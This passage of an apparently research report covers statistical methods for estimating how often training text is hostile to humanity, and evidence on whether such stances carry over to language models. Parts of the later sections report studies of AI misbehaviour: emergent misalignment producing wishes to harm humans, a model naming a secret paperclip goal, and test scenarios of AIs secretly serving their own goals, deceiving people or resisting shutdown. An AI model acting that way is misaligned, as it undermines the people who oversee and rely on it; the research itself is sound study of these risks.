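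Exploration by an agent isn't clearly better than reading a well-chosen sample. When the same model was given 300 documents that the language detector was unsure about, it proposed four rules that the speaker's labels supported. No agent run produced more than three such rules, and each run cost over twice as much.

### What open corpora can show about closed ones

An outside auditor can apply these methods only to open corpora, but these probably overlap a good deal with the leading laboratories' closed corpora. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues note that most widely used models are trained partly on Common Crawl and its derivatives, and that Common Crawl supplied 80% of the data for GPT-3. However, GPT-3 dates from 2020, so that figure is weak evidence of the proportions in a current model.

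The four open corpora that Ceron and colleagues studied agreed on the direction of every policy stance. The clearest differences in strength were on foreign policy and on economic policy, where the Pile and RefinedWeb both differed significantly from the two Dolma corpora. If stance toward humanity follows the same pattern, an open corpus would be a better guide to whether a closed corpus leans for or against humanity than to how strongly it leans. But all four corpora contain a great deal of public web text, so their agreement is weak evidence about material from elsewhere.

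A closed corpus may include licensed books, private archives, more languages and large amounts of model-written text. Open corpora also omit text. For example, the Apertus developers removed copyrighted material they identified, pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, and text in nine languages that a toxicity classifier rejected. A toxicity filter could easily remove some of the rants that a stance audit is meant to count, and a laboratory's own filter might be stricter or looser.

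Filtering for quality also changes the mix. Wettig and colleagues found that the filter behind FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb, tends to select kinds of text similar to those emphasized in a mix designed to raise scores on an exam-style test. That mix has more text about science, history and health, and more academic writing and question-and-answer forums. Two developers who start with the same crawl can therefore end up with different proportions of fiction and casual talk.

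An audit of an open corpus tells readers more about a closed one if it reports results by stratum, because they can then recalculate the total for any mix of text they think a laboratory plausibly uses. If hostile text makes up 1% of the tokens in fiction, 0.5% in forums and 0.05% elsewhere, a corpus with 5% fiction and 15% forums would contain 0.165% hostile text, while one with 20% fiction and 10% forums would contain 0.285%. The calculation assumes that fiction in the closed corpus resembles fiction in the open one, which may not hold if one consists of licensed novels and the other of amateur stories from the web.

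A laboratory could avoid these guesses by auditing its own corpus. It could apply a public codebook and labelling model to a random sample, then publish the prevalence in each stratum and each stratum's share of training tokens, counting repeats. It would not have to release any text. Outsiders would have to trust the laboratory's sampling or ask an independent auditor to repeat it on the laboratory's premises.

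## Estimating prevalence from imperfect labels

A labelling model that is right about 99% of documents can still give a badly wrong estimate of prevalence, because few documents express an attitude toward humanity. Suppose an auditor draws one million documents at random from a corpus, and 2,000 of them (0.2%) meet the codebook's definition of hostility to humanity. The auditor's model flags 85% of the hostile documents (its sensitivity) and leaves 99% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

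| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Not hostile | 9,980 | 988,020 | 998,000 |
| Total | 11,680 | 988,320 | 1,000,000 |

The model flags 1.17% of the documents, nearly six times the true share, and only about 15% of the flagged documents are hostile. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they screen for a rare disease, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula. If p is the true prevalence and q is the share that the test flags, then

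q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

When p is small, false positives make up most of q, so q changes little as p changes. In this example, q would still be 1% if the corpus had no hostile documents, and only 1.34% if it had twice as many as it does.

False positives also push net stance toward zero. If 0.3% of the documents are favourable to humanity and the model identifies them as accurately as it does unfavourable ones, the true net stance is +0.20, but the raw labels give +0.03. A reader would wrongly conclude that the corpus is almost balanced.

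### Correcting with error rates

Solving the formula for p gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from a 1978 paper on screening tests:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.01168 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00168 / 0.84 = 0.2%, which is correct. But the auditor has to know the specificity very precisely, because the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers.

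Suppose the auditor estimates specificity from 500 hand-labelled documents that are not hostile. The model should flag about five of them, but the number varies by chance.

| False positives among 500 | Estimated specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.4% | 0.67% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 0.44% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 0.20% |
| 6 | 98.8% | −0.04% |
| 7 | 98.6% | −0.28% |

A sixth false positive makes the estimate negative, and over a third of such samples will contain six or more. Uncertainty about specificity alone gives the estimate a standard error of 0.53 percentage points, more than twice the prevalence. Reducing that standard error to 0.05 points would take about 56,000 hand-labelled documents.

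This happens in medical studies. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the formula to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The validation study included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. If two of the 32 had tested positive, the estimate would have been below zero.

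A test with a specificity above 99% can have the same problem. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* describes an early antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California. Pooled evidence put the test's specificity at 99.5%, with a 95% interval from 98.8% to 99.8%. At a specificity of 98.8%, 1.2% of uninfected people would test positive. The survey team's revised prevalence estimate was also 1.2% before weighting for demographics, and one reanalysis gave a range from 0% to 2.1%.

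*Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) objects that the Rogan-Gladen estimator often gives negative values and treats the test's accuracy as known. Rogan and Gladen also provided an interval that allows for estimated accuracy, but *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that the interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. A Bayesian analysis can rule out negative prevalence, but it can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having seen only five false positives.

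The error rates must also come from the same kind of text as the corpus being measured. Edwards and colleagues make this a condition of the method, and a gold set of passages about humanity would violate it. For example, the model may wrongly flag 5% of essays on human nature but almost no plumbing manuals. An auditor who applied the 5% rate to the whole corpus would get a prevalence of about −5%.

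### Correcting with the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the classifier's average over the whole sample and subtract its average error on the gold labels:

estimate = average model label − average of (model label − human label) on the gold set

Each label is 1 for hostile and 0 for not hostile. If the auditor draws the gold set at random from the same documents, the estimate is right on average, no matter how poor the classifier is.

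With 2,000 gold labels, the auditor can expect about four hostile documents and about 23 flags. The model's average error is then roughly 0.97 percentage points, and subtracting it from the 1.17% flag rate gives an estimate of 0.20%. But the standard error of this estimate is about 0.23 points, compared with 0.10 points if the auditor ignored the model and counted the hostile documents among the same 2,000.

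The model makes the estimate worse because its mistakes are more common than hostile documents. In a gold set of 2,000, each document moves the estimate by 0.05 percentage points. The hand count depends on the number of hostile documents in the gold set, which is four, give or take two. PPI depends on the number of model mistakes in it, which is about twenty, give or take four or five.

As a rule of thumb, plain PPI is better than hand labels alone only if more than half of the model's flags are right, which in this example would require a specificity of about 99.83%. Halterman and Keith recommend plain PPI with randomly drawn gold labels for estimating how common a type of document is. This is sound advice for protests in a news collection, but for an attitude found in one document in 500, plain PPI would do worse than hand labels alone.

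Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, acknowledge that plain PPI can do worse than hand labels and add a setting, λ, that controls how much weight the model gets:

estimate = average human label + λ × (average model label on all documents − average model label on the gold set)

When λ is 1 this is plain PPI, and when λ is 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. The best λ here is about 0.145. Each flag then counts as about a seventh of a case, which makes sense because about one flag in seven is correct. The standard error falls to 0.094 points, a little lower than with the human labels alone and about what 280 more human labels would achieve.

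| Method, with 2,000 random gold labels | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.27 |
| Plain PPI | 0.23 |
| Hand labels only | 0.10 |
| PPI++ | 0.094 |

These figures come from variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that, for yes/no labels and large samples, plain PPI is at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen, and that no method using the same random gold labels and model labels is more precise than the best-tuned PPI++. It also tests the methods on real data, using language models to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. With human labels for a tenth of the data, the 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 for plain PPI and 27 to 30 for PPI++. In some tests, intervals based on the uncorrected model labels never contained the true value.

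That test involved preferences split about evenly, and the team's simulations covered only prevalences from 10% to 90%. At a prevalence of 0.2%, the auditor has to estimate λ from about four hostile documents. About one gold set in 55 would contain no hostile documents, and the hand count would then be zero with an apparent standard error of zero. An auditor should therefore treat 0.094 as a planning figure. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating in advance how many gold labels a study needs.

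### Moving the gold labels

A uniformly sampled gold set wastes most of its labels, because only about 23 of the 2,000 fall on flagged documents, where most of the hostile text is. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that PPI is identical to an estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976, and that PPI++ matches another established survey method. Survey research also has a well-developed theory of how to distribute expensive measurements.

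The standard rule is Neyman allocation, which gives each stratum a number of labels proportional to N × S (*TS-Neyman*, 2026). N is the stratum's size and S is the standard deviation of the true labels within it. For yes/no labels, S is √(r(1 − r)), where r is the share of items in the stratum whose true label is yes.

| Stratum | N | r | S | N × S | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 11,680 | 14.6% | 0.353 | 4,119 | about 390 |
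| Not flagged | 988,320 | 0.030% | 0.0174 | 17,217 | about 1,610 |

Once the auditor weights each group by its true share, the standard error is about 0.05 points, half that of the hand count. A uniform hand-labelled sample would need almost 8,800 documents to match it. The auditor doesn't know r beforehand, but the split needn't be exact. If each group got 1,000 labels, the standard error would be 0.056 points.

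Neyman's rule can mislead an auditor who estimates S from a small pilot. If the pilot finds no hostile documents in the unflagged group, the estimated S is zero and the rule gives that group no more labels. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes a dataset in which human judgements didn't vary at all in the five lowest-scoring strata, so it made sense to use labels elsewhere, but the study still allocated at least two to every stratum. Two would be almost useless for measuring attitudes toward humanity, since only about one in 3,300 unflagged documents is hostile.

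The auditor may also want to compare kinds of text, such as fiction and forum posts. Mozer shows that a single correction for the whole sample cancels out when the auditor subtracts one group's estimate from the other's. If the model's labels overstate hostility by 2 points in fiction and by 0.5 points in forums, the comparison will overstate fiction's hostility relative to forums by 1.5 points. More gold labels won't fix this unless each kind of text gets its own correction, based on its own gold labels. In the simulations of *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024), correcting strata separately also gave narrower intervals than PPI++ when the classifier's bias or noise differed between strata, and did about as well otherwise.

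### Cases the model missed

Even with a standard error of 0.05 points, the auditor can get a misleadingly narrow confidence interval. The 1,610 unflagged labels will contain about 0.5 hostile documents on average, and there is a 61% chance that they contain none. If they contain none, the auditor estimates the prevalence from the flagged group alone, at about 0.17%. The usual formula then treats the unflagged group as having no variance and gives a 95% interval from 0.13% to 0.21%.

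The true rate among unflagged documents could be above zero even though a sample of 1,610 contained no cases. If that rate is r, the chance of finding none is (1 − r)^1610. Setting this chance to 5% gives r = 0.186%, close to the shortcut of 3 divided by the number of labels. Since unflagged documents make up 98.8% of the total, missed cases could account for as much as 0.18% of all documents. Including them would bring the total to about 0.35%, twice the estimate.

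Labelling more unflagged documents lowers this limit slowly. Reducing it to 0.02 percentage points would mean labelling almost 15,000 such documents and finding none hostile.

Screening for any mention of humanity helps much more. Suppose the screen keeps 5% of the documents, including every hostile one and everything the model flagged. The unflagged documents it keeps make up only 3.8% of the sample. If none of 1,610 of these documents were hostile, the upper limit on missed hostile text would be about 0.007 percentage points.

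In this example, though, the auditor would find about 13 missed documents among the 1,610 labeled, because all 300 missed documents would be among the 38,320 that the screen kept and the model didn't flag. The auditor could then estimate the amount of missed text instead of only putting an upper limit on it. The standard error of the total falls to 0.022 points, or to 0.017 if the auditor moves labels until about 1,100 are on flagged documents.

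These gains depend on the screen losing no hostile documents. If it loses 5% of them, the 100 missing documents amount to 0.01 points, more than the 0.007-point limit. An auditor who labels 1,000 rejected documents and finds none hostile has shown only that the loss is below about 0.28 points.

Testing the screen on hostile documents the auditor already has takes less work. If the screen keeps all 300 documents in a test set, it probably loses less than 1% of hostile documents, or 0.002 points. But a representative set is hard to find. Documents found by searching for "mankind" will pass easily, so the set has to include some that people found in other ways, such as by reading whole novels and forum threads.

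The assumption is still easier to defend for this screen than for a stance classifier. The proposed codebook gives no label to a passage that never refers to human beings in general, so the screen only has to detect such references, not interpret sarcasm or identify the speaker. The safest report gives the prevalence among documents that pass the screen and states separately how many relevant documents the screen might have missed.

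### Letting the model's confidence guide the labelling

An auditor can also choose gold documents one by one, favouring those the model is likely to mislabel. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version of this called confidence-driven inference. The model labels every text and then, in response to a second prompt, gives the probability that its label is right. As human labels come in, the auditor trains a small model to predict the squared error of the label from this probability. Each text's chance of getting a human label is proportional to the square root of its predicted squared error.

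The estimate is the average over all documents of

λ × model label + (human label − λ × model label) / π

Here π is the document's chance of selection, and the second term applies only to documents with a human label. Dividing by π corrects for unequal chances of selection. The setting λ has the same purpose as in PPI++.

Gligorić and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, with 500 human labels for each. One task used 2,300 news headlines about global warming to measure whether words such as "expert" and "proven" were associated with agreement that warming is a serious concern. Using the model's confidence to select headlines for human labeling made the estimate as precise as it would have been with 103% more human labels. When the headlines were instead selected uniformly at random, adding the model's labels was equivalent to having only 14% more human labels. For estimates of the share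 of left-leaning articles in a news sample, the gains were 30% with confidence-driven selection and 21% with uniform selection.

The headline task also shows that a model can match human annotators well and still produce a misleading result. GPT-4o matched the annotators better there than on the team's other datasets, with a kappa of 0.57. Yet in the model's labels alone, such words were associated with more agreement, when they were actually associated with less. None of the 100 intervals based only on those labels contained the true value.

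When an attitude is rare, the danger is that the model will miss it with high confidence. Suppose the model confidently labels a sarcastic attack on the human race as praise, so the document has only a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a human label. If the auditor draws it, it counts as 10,000 documents and raises the estimate by one percentage point, five times the true prevalence. If no such document is drawn, nothing in the interval indicates that any exist. Gligorić and colleagues added noise to the confidence scores and still found gains, though smaller ones. They warn, however, that badly chosen sampling probabilities can make the estimate less accurate than uniform sampling would.

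A minimum chance of selection, as in Pinterest's sampling design, limits this risk. If every unflagged document has at least a one-in-1,000 chance, a document the model confidently missed adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the estimate, and the minimum requires about 990 labels. The auditor can use the remaining labels on documents the model is unsure about.

Later methods refine how the auditor chooses documents and when to stop, but they still require this minimum. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) links the choice of documents to Neyman allocation, and it too has to estimate where the uncertainty lies from model predictions and uncertainty scores. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses intervals that remain valid however often the auditor checks them, so labelling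 can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. On news headlines, 55% of which were misinformation, this method needed 616 human labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the best competing method. An interval that wide would be almost useless for estimating a prevalence of 0.2%.

### When the human labels disagree

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable annotators can disagree, but leave the problem to future work. An audit of attitudes toward humanity has to account for this disagreement, and the following procedure is a proposal for doing so.

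At least three trained annotators should label each flagged gold document independently. The human label in the formulas can then be a fraction, such as 2/3 when two of the three call a document hostile, so an ambiguous joke doesn't have to count as entirely hostile or not hostile. The estimate becomes the share of documents that a trained reader would call hostile, averaged over readers.

Suppose three annotators find 48, 57 and 66 hostile documents among the 390 flagged ones. Depending on whose labels are used, the flagged group would contribute 0.14, 0.17 or 0.20 percentage points to the prevalence estimate. The standard deviation between annotators is about 0.027 percentage points, larger than the group's sampling error of 0.021. Auditors who used only one annotator would face the same uncertainty but couldn't estimate it from their labels.

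Adding annotators reduces this part of the error, but adding documents doesn't, because a strict annotator stays strict. To include it in the interval, the auditor can repeat the whole calculation several thousand times, each time drawing documents at random with replacement from each stratum of the gold set, and drawing annotators in the same way. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Three annotators are a very small sample of readers, so the auditor should also publish the estimate for each one. The auditor still needs the limit on missed cases, because resampling a gold stratum with no hostile documents will never produce one.

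Mistakes matter more in the unflagged group. If annotators wrongly label one unflagged document in 1,000 as hostile, they add 0.1 percentage points to the estimated prevalence, which is half the true figure. A second annotator should read every unflagged document labeled hostile. This removes false alarms but doesn't find hostility the first annotator missed, so the second annotator should also read a random sample of the rest, without knowing the first annotator's labels.

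### What to publish

The main result should be a table of prevalence by attitude and holder, with separate rows for cases such as authors who condemn humanity and characters who wish it harm. Each entry needs an interval and the number of gold cases behind it, because dividing the cases this way leaves few in each entry. The 390 flagged documents in the example contain about 57 hostile ones. If 11 of these express a character's hostility, the estimate for characters is 0.03%, with a standard error of about 0.01 points before allowing for missed cases.

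Net stance needs its own confidence interval. If an audit estimates that 0.3% of documents are favourable and 0.2% unfavourable, each with an independent standard error of 0.05 percentage points, the net stance is +0.20, with a 95% interval from about −0.08 to +0.48. Because this interval includes zero, the audit has not established whether the text leans for or against humanity, and reporting +0.20 alone would mislead readers into thinking it had.

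Other researchers also need enough detail to check the figures or recalculate them:

1. The full codebook, including its examples and its rules for irony and ambiguous pronouns. The four protest codebooks that Halterman and Keith compared range from about 40 words to over 700, so the name of a label isn't enough.
2. The corpus version, the unit of counting, the strata, and every gold document's chance of selection.
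3. The labelling model's version and prompt, with its raw prevalence beside the corrected one.
4. The gold labels from each annotator before any discussion, with agreement reported for each attitude.
5. The number of unflagged and screened-out documents that people read, the number of cases they found, and the resulting limit on missed text.

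## Whether the stance of training text carries over to models

Even a precise audit of training text does not establish what attitudes a model trained on it will have. Researchers hold three views on how the two are related. One is that a model reproduces the balance of its training text, so a corpus with twice as much praise of humanity as blame would produce a model that leans toward praise. Another is that a model learns to write as many different characters, including the assistant, whose attitudes depend on the text that shaped that character. A third is that post-training sets most of the attitudes users meet, whatever the pretraining corpus contained. Each view has some evidence, but nearly all of it concerns politics or AI systems, not humanity.

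### Whether models repeat the balance of their text

Ceron and colleagues compared the stances they found in each corpus with the answers of models trained on it. They used 239 policy statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. A model that agrees with free childcare on three days a week, for example, scores as favouring a larger welfare state.

Models often change their answers when the wording changes, so the team wrote each statement in six forms: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. It combined these with 12 sets of instructions and drew 30 answers to each combination. That makes 2,160 answers per statement and more than half a million per model. The model's stance on a policy is

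stance = average of (a × r) over the statements about that policy

Here a is +1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it, and r is the model's response, from −1 (disagree) to +1 (agree). The reversed wordings help expose a model that agrees with everything, since agreeing with both a statement and its negation is not a stance.

The team then calculated Pearson's r, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. An r of 1 means they move together perfectly, and an r of 0 means they show no such relationship.

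| Model | Text compared | r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3, after training on example conversations | Those conversations | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, after training on preferred answers | Those answers | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

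The final Olmo 3 model also scored 0.93, and the average over all seven comparisons is 0.88. Pythia's correlation is not statistically significant. Pythia is an older base model that often failed to give a valid answer, and it showed no significant stance on four of the eight issues.

The intervals are wide because each correlation uses only eight pairs of numbers, one per issue. A standard approximation converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n pairs. For r = 0.92 and n = 8, z is 1.59 with a standard error of 0.45, and converting back gives an interval from 0.61 to 0.99. With 32 issues, the same r would have an interval from 0.84 to 0.96. An auditor who compared a corpus and a model on the five attitudes to humanity proposed above would have only five pairs, so the same r would have an interval from 0.20 to 0.99.

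Ceron and colleagues state that their correlations don't show that changing the training text would change the model. The correlations also can't show that a model learned its stance from its own corpus, because the four pretraining corpora agree so closely. Falcon's answers would probably correlate with Dolma about as well as with its own corpus, RefinedWeb.

Correlation also doesn't measure how favourable the stances are overall, which is what most people would want to know about humanity. If a corpus had net stances of −0.2, 0 and +0.2 on three issues and a model scored +0.3, +0.5 and +0.7, r would be exactly 1, even though the corpus was balanced overall and the model was favourable on all three issues.

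*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) makes a second comparison, using narrower questions from 32 US Supreme Court cases, such as whether states could ban religious gatherings during the pandemic. An earlier survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans about each ruling. The team put the same questions to eight post-trained models, 30 times each. They then searched five corpora for keywords from each case and had the model Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the ruling.

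The answers of two versions of an earlier Olmo model had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with the stance of Dolma, the corpus used to train them. The corpus figures therefore account for about a third to two-fifths of the variation in the models' answers. Errors in measuring the text may have lowered the correlations. The keyword search found only 206 Dolma documents for a case about lethal injection, and Llama's ratings of 80 documents had a correlation of 0.68 with people's ratings of the same documents.

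Most models showed no significant correlation with the people surveyed. Llama 3 70B was an exception. Its correlation was 0.48 with Democratic respondents and 0.53 with RedPajama, the closest public approximation to its training text, but the difference could be due to chance. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, matched none of the corpora tested for it, which Xu and colleagues tentatively attribute to its non-English text. GPT-4o matched Dolma and two other open corpora better than it matched the surveyed groups, although OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's training text. This result supports the suspicion that one large web corpus can substitute for another, at least on political questions.

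If the result extends beyond politics, a model's views will be closer to what people write than to what they think. What people write about humanity could differ a good deal from what they think of it, because someone with an ordinary, mild liking for other people has little reason to write about it.

### The text that shapes the assistant

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the assistant is something like a character in a story. All three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and they credit the basic idea to earlier writers. On their account, a base model resembles an author. To predict the next line of a forum argument or a novel, it has to model the people in it, so it learns to write as many different personas. Post-training then refines one of these, the helpful assistant.

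In its formal version, the persona selection model treats this as updating on evidence. Pretraining gives the base model a range of hypotheses about what the assistant is like, and each example in post-training favours the hypotheses that predicted the assistant's answer. In the notation of probability,

P(persona | training answers) ∝ P(persona) × P(training answers | persona)

An invented example shows how this would apply to attitudes to humanity. Suppose a base model gives a probability of 90% to assistant personas that like people and 10% to personas that despise people but stay polite, and post-training then uses 100 conversations. If the friendly personas would give the desired answer with a probability of 0.90 each time and the misanthropic ones with a probability of 0.85, the misanthropic share falls from 10% to about 0.04%. If both would give it with a probability of 0.90, the share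 stays at 10%.

On this reading, post-training quickly removes an attitude that affects the answers it rewards, but leaves one that never shows in them. Marks and colleagues think the strict version, in which all post-training works this way, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

Marks and colleagues' best evidence comes from training that has unexpectedly broad effects. After learning to write code with security holes, a model may express a wish to harm humans in unrelated conversations. They explain this by noting that someone who writes such code without being asked could reasonably be considered malicious. If the user's message in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code, the broad effect disappears.

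They also cite researchers who looked inside GPT-4o after similar training and found an internal feature that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. A villain's contempt for humanity might therefore teach a model how villains talk and also add to the characters that later training can bring out by accident.

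Since the model learns early in post-training that the assistant is an AI, text about AI characters should matter most. In one test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about a secret goal, and the model's continuation gave its goal as making paperclips. This goal is a stock example in stories of AI takeover, and Anthropic is very unlikely to have trained the model to have it. Human characters matter too. Another study found that the internal representation of the assistant lies close to those of helpful professionals, and that a similar pattern exists before post-training. How nurses and librarians speak about people may therefore affect the assistant more than their share of the corpus suggests.

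Marks and colleagues describe one way a model could become hostile without training on text that is hostile to humanity. If the model represents the assistant as a being with human-like feelings that people have mistreated, it may also predict that the assistant resents its developer or humanity as a whole. The corpus would only have to show that mistreated people tend to bear grudges, which it surely does, and an audit of stance toward humanity would not detect this.

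The theory is hard to refute because it can explain human-like and unhuman-like behaviour equally well, and so makes few firm predictions. For example, models make errors no person would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues treat these errors as a faulty performance of the character rather than as evidence that there is no character, which may be right. They leave open whether the persona explains everything the assistant does or whether the underlying model could have aims of its own. They also expect that much more post-training could make the theory less accurate, though they saw no clear sign of this during 2025.

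### An experiment with text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* provides causal evidence, because its researchers trained models from scratch and changed only the text about AI. The four main models each had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. One model was trained on ordinary text. For another, the researchers used a keyword filter to remove most discussion of AI and replaced it with other documents from the same corpus. The remaining two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's. The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film summaries.

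The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly serve the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks about AI safety. The team made synthetic documents only for the article questions, so the textbook questions test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

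| Base model | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the 45% for ordinary text doesn't show a strong preference for misbehaviour. The drop to 31% after filtering is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm.

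All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text gave misaligned answers to 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model whose training text included aligned examples. The gap between them was 25 points, down from 36 before post-training. The model whose training text included misaligned examples ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in post-training.

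These results support the claim that pretraining text affects how models behave, but they don't fit a simple rule that models repeat the balance of what they read. Similar amounts of aligned and misaligned examples had very different effects, and after post-training the misaligned examples no longer made the model worse than ordinary text did. The persona view fits better, since an aligned example shows how an AI might behave in a situation that ordinary text seldom covers. In many of the aligned examples, the AI considers the misaligned action and rejects it.

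The experiment has several limits. The team trained each model only once because of the cost, so it couldn't measure how much results vary between runs. For each article question, the aligned model had access to about 2,800 documents on similar situations, far more than any natural corpus would contain. The models also only had to choose between two written answers, which is easier than behaving well in a long task.

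The most important limit here is that the experiment deliberately varied what its four models' training text said about AI, not what it said about humanity. Its documents show AI systems resisting or accepting shutdown, and deceiving people or being honest with them. A model may copy characters described as AIs because it learns that it is an AI, but there is no equally direct reason for it to adopt a columnist's opinion of people.

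*Social Priors* comes closer. It trained an existing model, Qwen3-32B, on descriptions of AI users as cooperative, legitimately self-interested, focused on their tasks or antisocial. It repeated the training three times for each set of descriptions and measured changes on 26 scales of belief about the world, such as whether it is safe, just or cooperative. It reports that the descriptions affected how models trust and cooperate. But users are only the people an AI system deals with, and a low opinion of them need not extend to humanity as a whole.

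An experiment on text about humanity could use the same design as *Alignment Pretraining*. One model would be trained on added documents that praise human beings, another on added documents that condemn them, and the text about AI would stay the same. Further versions could attribute the same condemnation to essayists, human villains or fictional AIs. If models simply repeat the balance of praise and condemnation in their training text, the speaker should make little difference. If the persona view is right, condemnation from fictional AIs should have the largest effect.

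A study of whether training text's stance on humanity carries over to models could start from an existing base model instead of training every model from scratch, which took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip for each model in *Alignment Pretraining*. The paper also tested adding aligned documents only in an extra one billion tokens at the end of base training. After post-training, that model gave 15.2% misaligned answers, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout.

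### What post-training changes

Few researchers argue outright that post-training determines a model's attitudes, but much safety work assumes it does. *Alignment Pretraining* describes this as treating a pretrained model as relatively neutral material that later training shapes.

Marks and colleagues found that post-training had given Claude Sonnet 4.5 a preference that affected even its predictions of the user's half of the conversation. They gave the model a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a plan for poisoning a city's water, and had it predict the result. It gave a probability of 88% to the side that led to the puzzle and 1% to the other. Over many such pairs of tasks, the base version, which had no post-training, usually gave each side about 50%.

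The political studies suggest the opposite. Ceron and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model already leaned in the same direction as its post-trained versions, and that post-training mainly changed how strongly it leaned. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between their models' answers and post-training data.

But the Olmo 3 data can't show which stage matters more, because the post-training text leaned the same way as the pretraining text. A model that lost its pretraining stance and then acquired a similar one in post-training would look much like a model that kept the original. A better test would use a model whose pretraining and post-training text lean in opposite directions. Attitudes to humanity could provide such a test if an audit found a pretraining corpus that was hostile to humanity on balance, since developers train assistants to be considerate toward people.

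Whether the stance carries over may also depend on the context in which a model is writing. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation. It continued with the file data of a programming notebook, as a base model might. Post-training may therefore largely govern the assistant's voice in a chat and have less effect on what the model writes elsewhere, including the speech of its fictional characters.

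The evidence suggests that models acquire tendencies in pretraining, and that post-training most changes the tendencies its examples relate to. How much this applies to attitudes toward humanity is unknown, because nobody seems to have measured those attitudes in both a model and its training text.

### Asking models about people

Checking whether a stance carries over requires measuring the model as well as the text. In *Measurement of LLM's Philosophies of Human Nature*, Ni, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted Wrightsman's questionnaire for language models. They reported a "systemic lack of trust in humans" and found that more intelligent models trusted humans less. Having models work through invented moral scenarios and revise their values raised trust more than giving them instructions or a persona did.

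These findings are from April 2025, and developers have since released several generations of models. Even for the models tested, the link with intelligence may have another cause, since more capable models usually also differ from weaker ones in their training text and post-training. Low trust also differs from misanthropy, since an assistant that expects people to make mistakes may still want them to do well.

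*Worldviews in Large Language Models* includes a survey of 42 questions, one of which asks whether the moral inclinations innate in human beings are good, evil or both. Allowing "both" is sensible because many people believe it, but the question covers only beliefs about human nature, not feelings toward humanity or views on its welfare or continuation.

One objection to all such questionnaires is that they assume a person's answers to related questions come from one underlying trait, so that someone who thinks people lie will usually also think they cheat. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) tested this assumption and found that the structure behind models' answers was largely arbitrary and very different from the human one. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) makes the same objection in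 its title.

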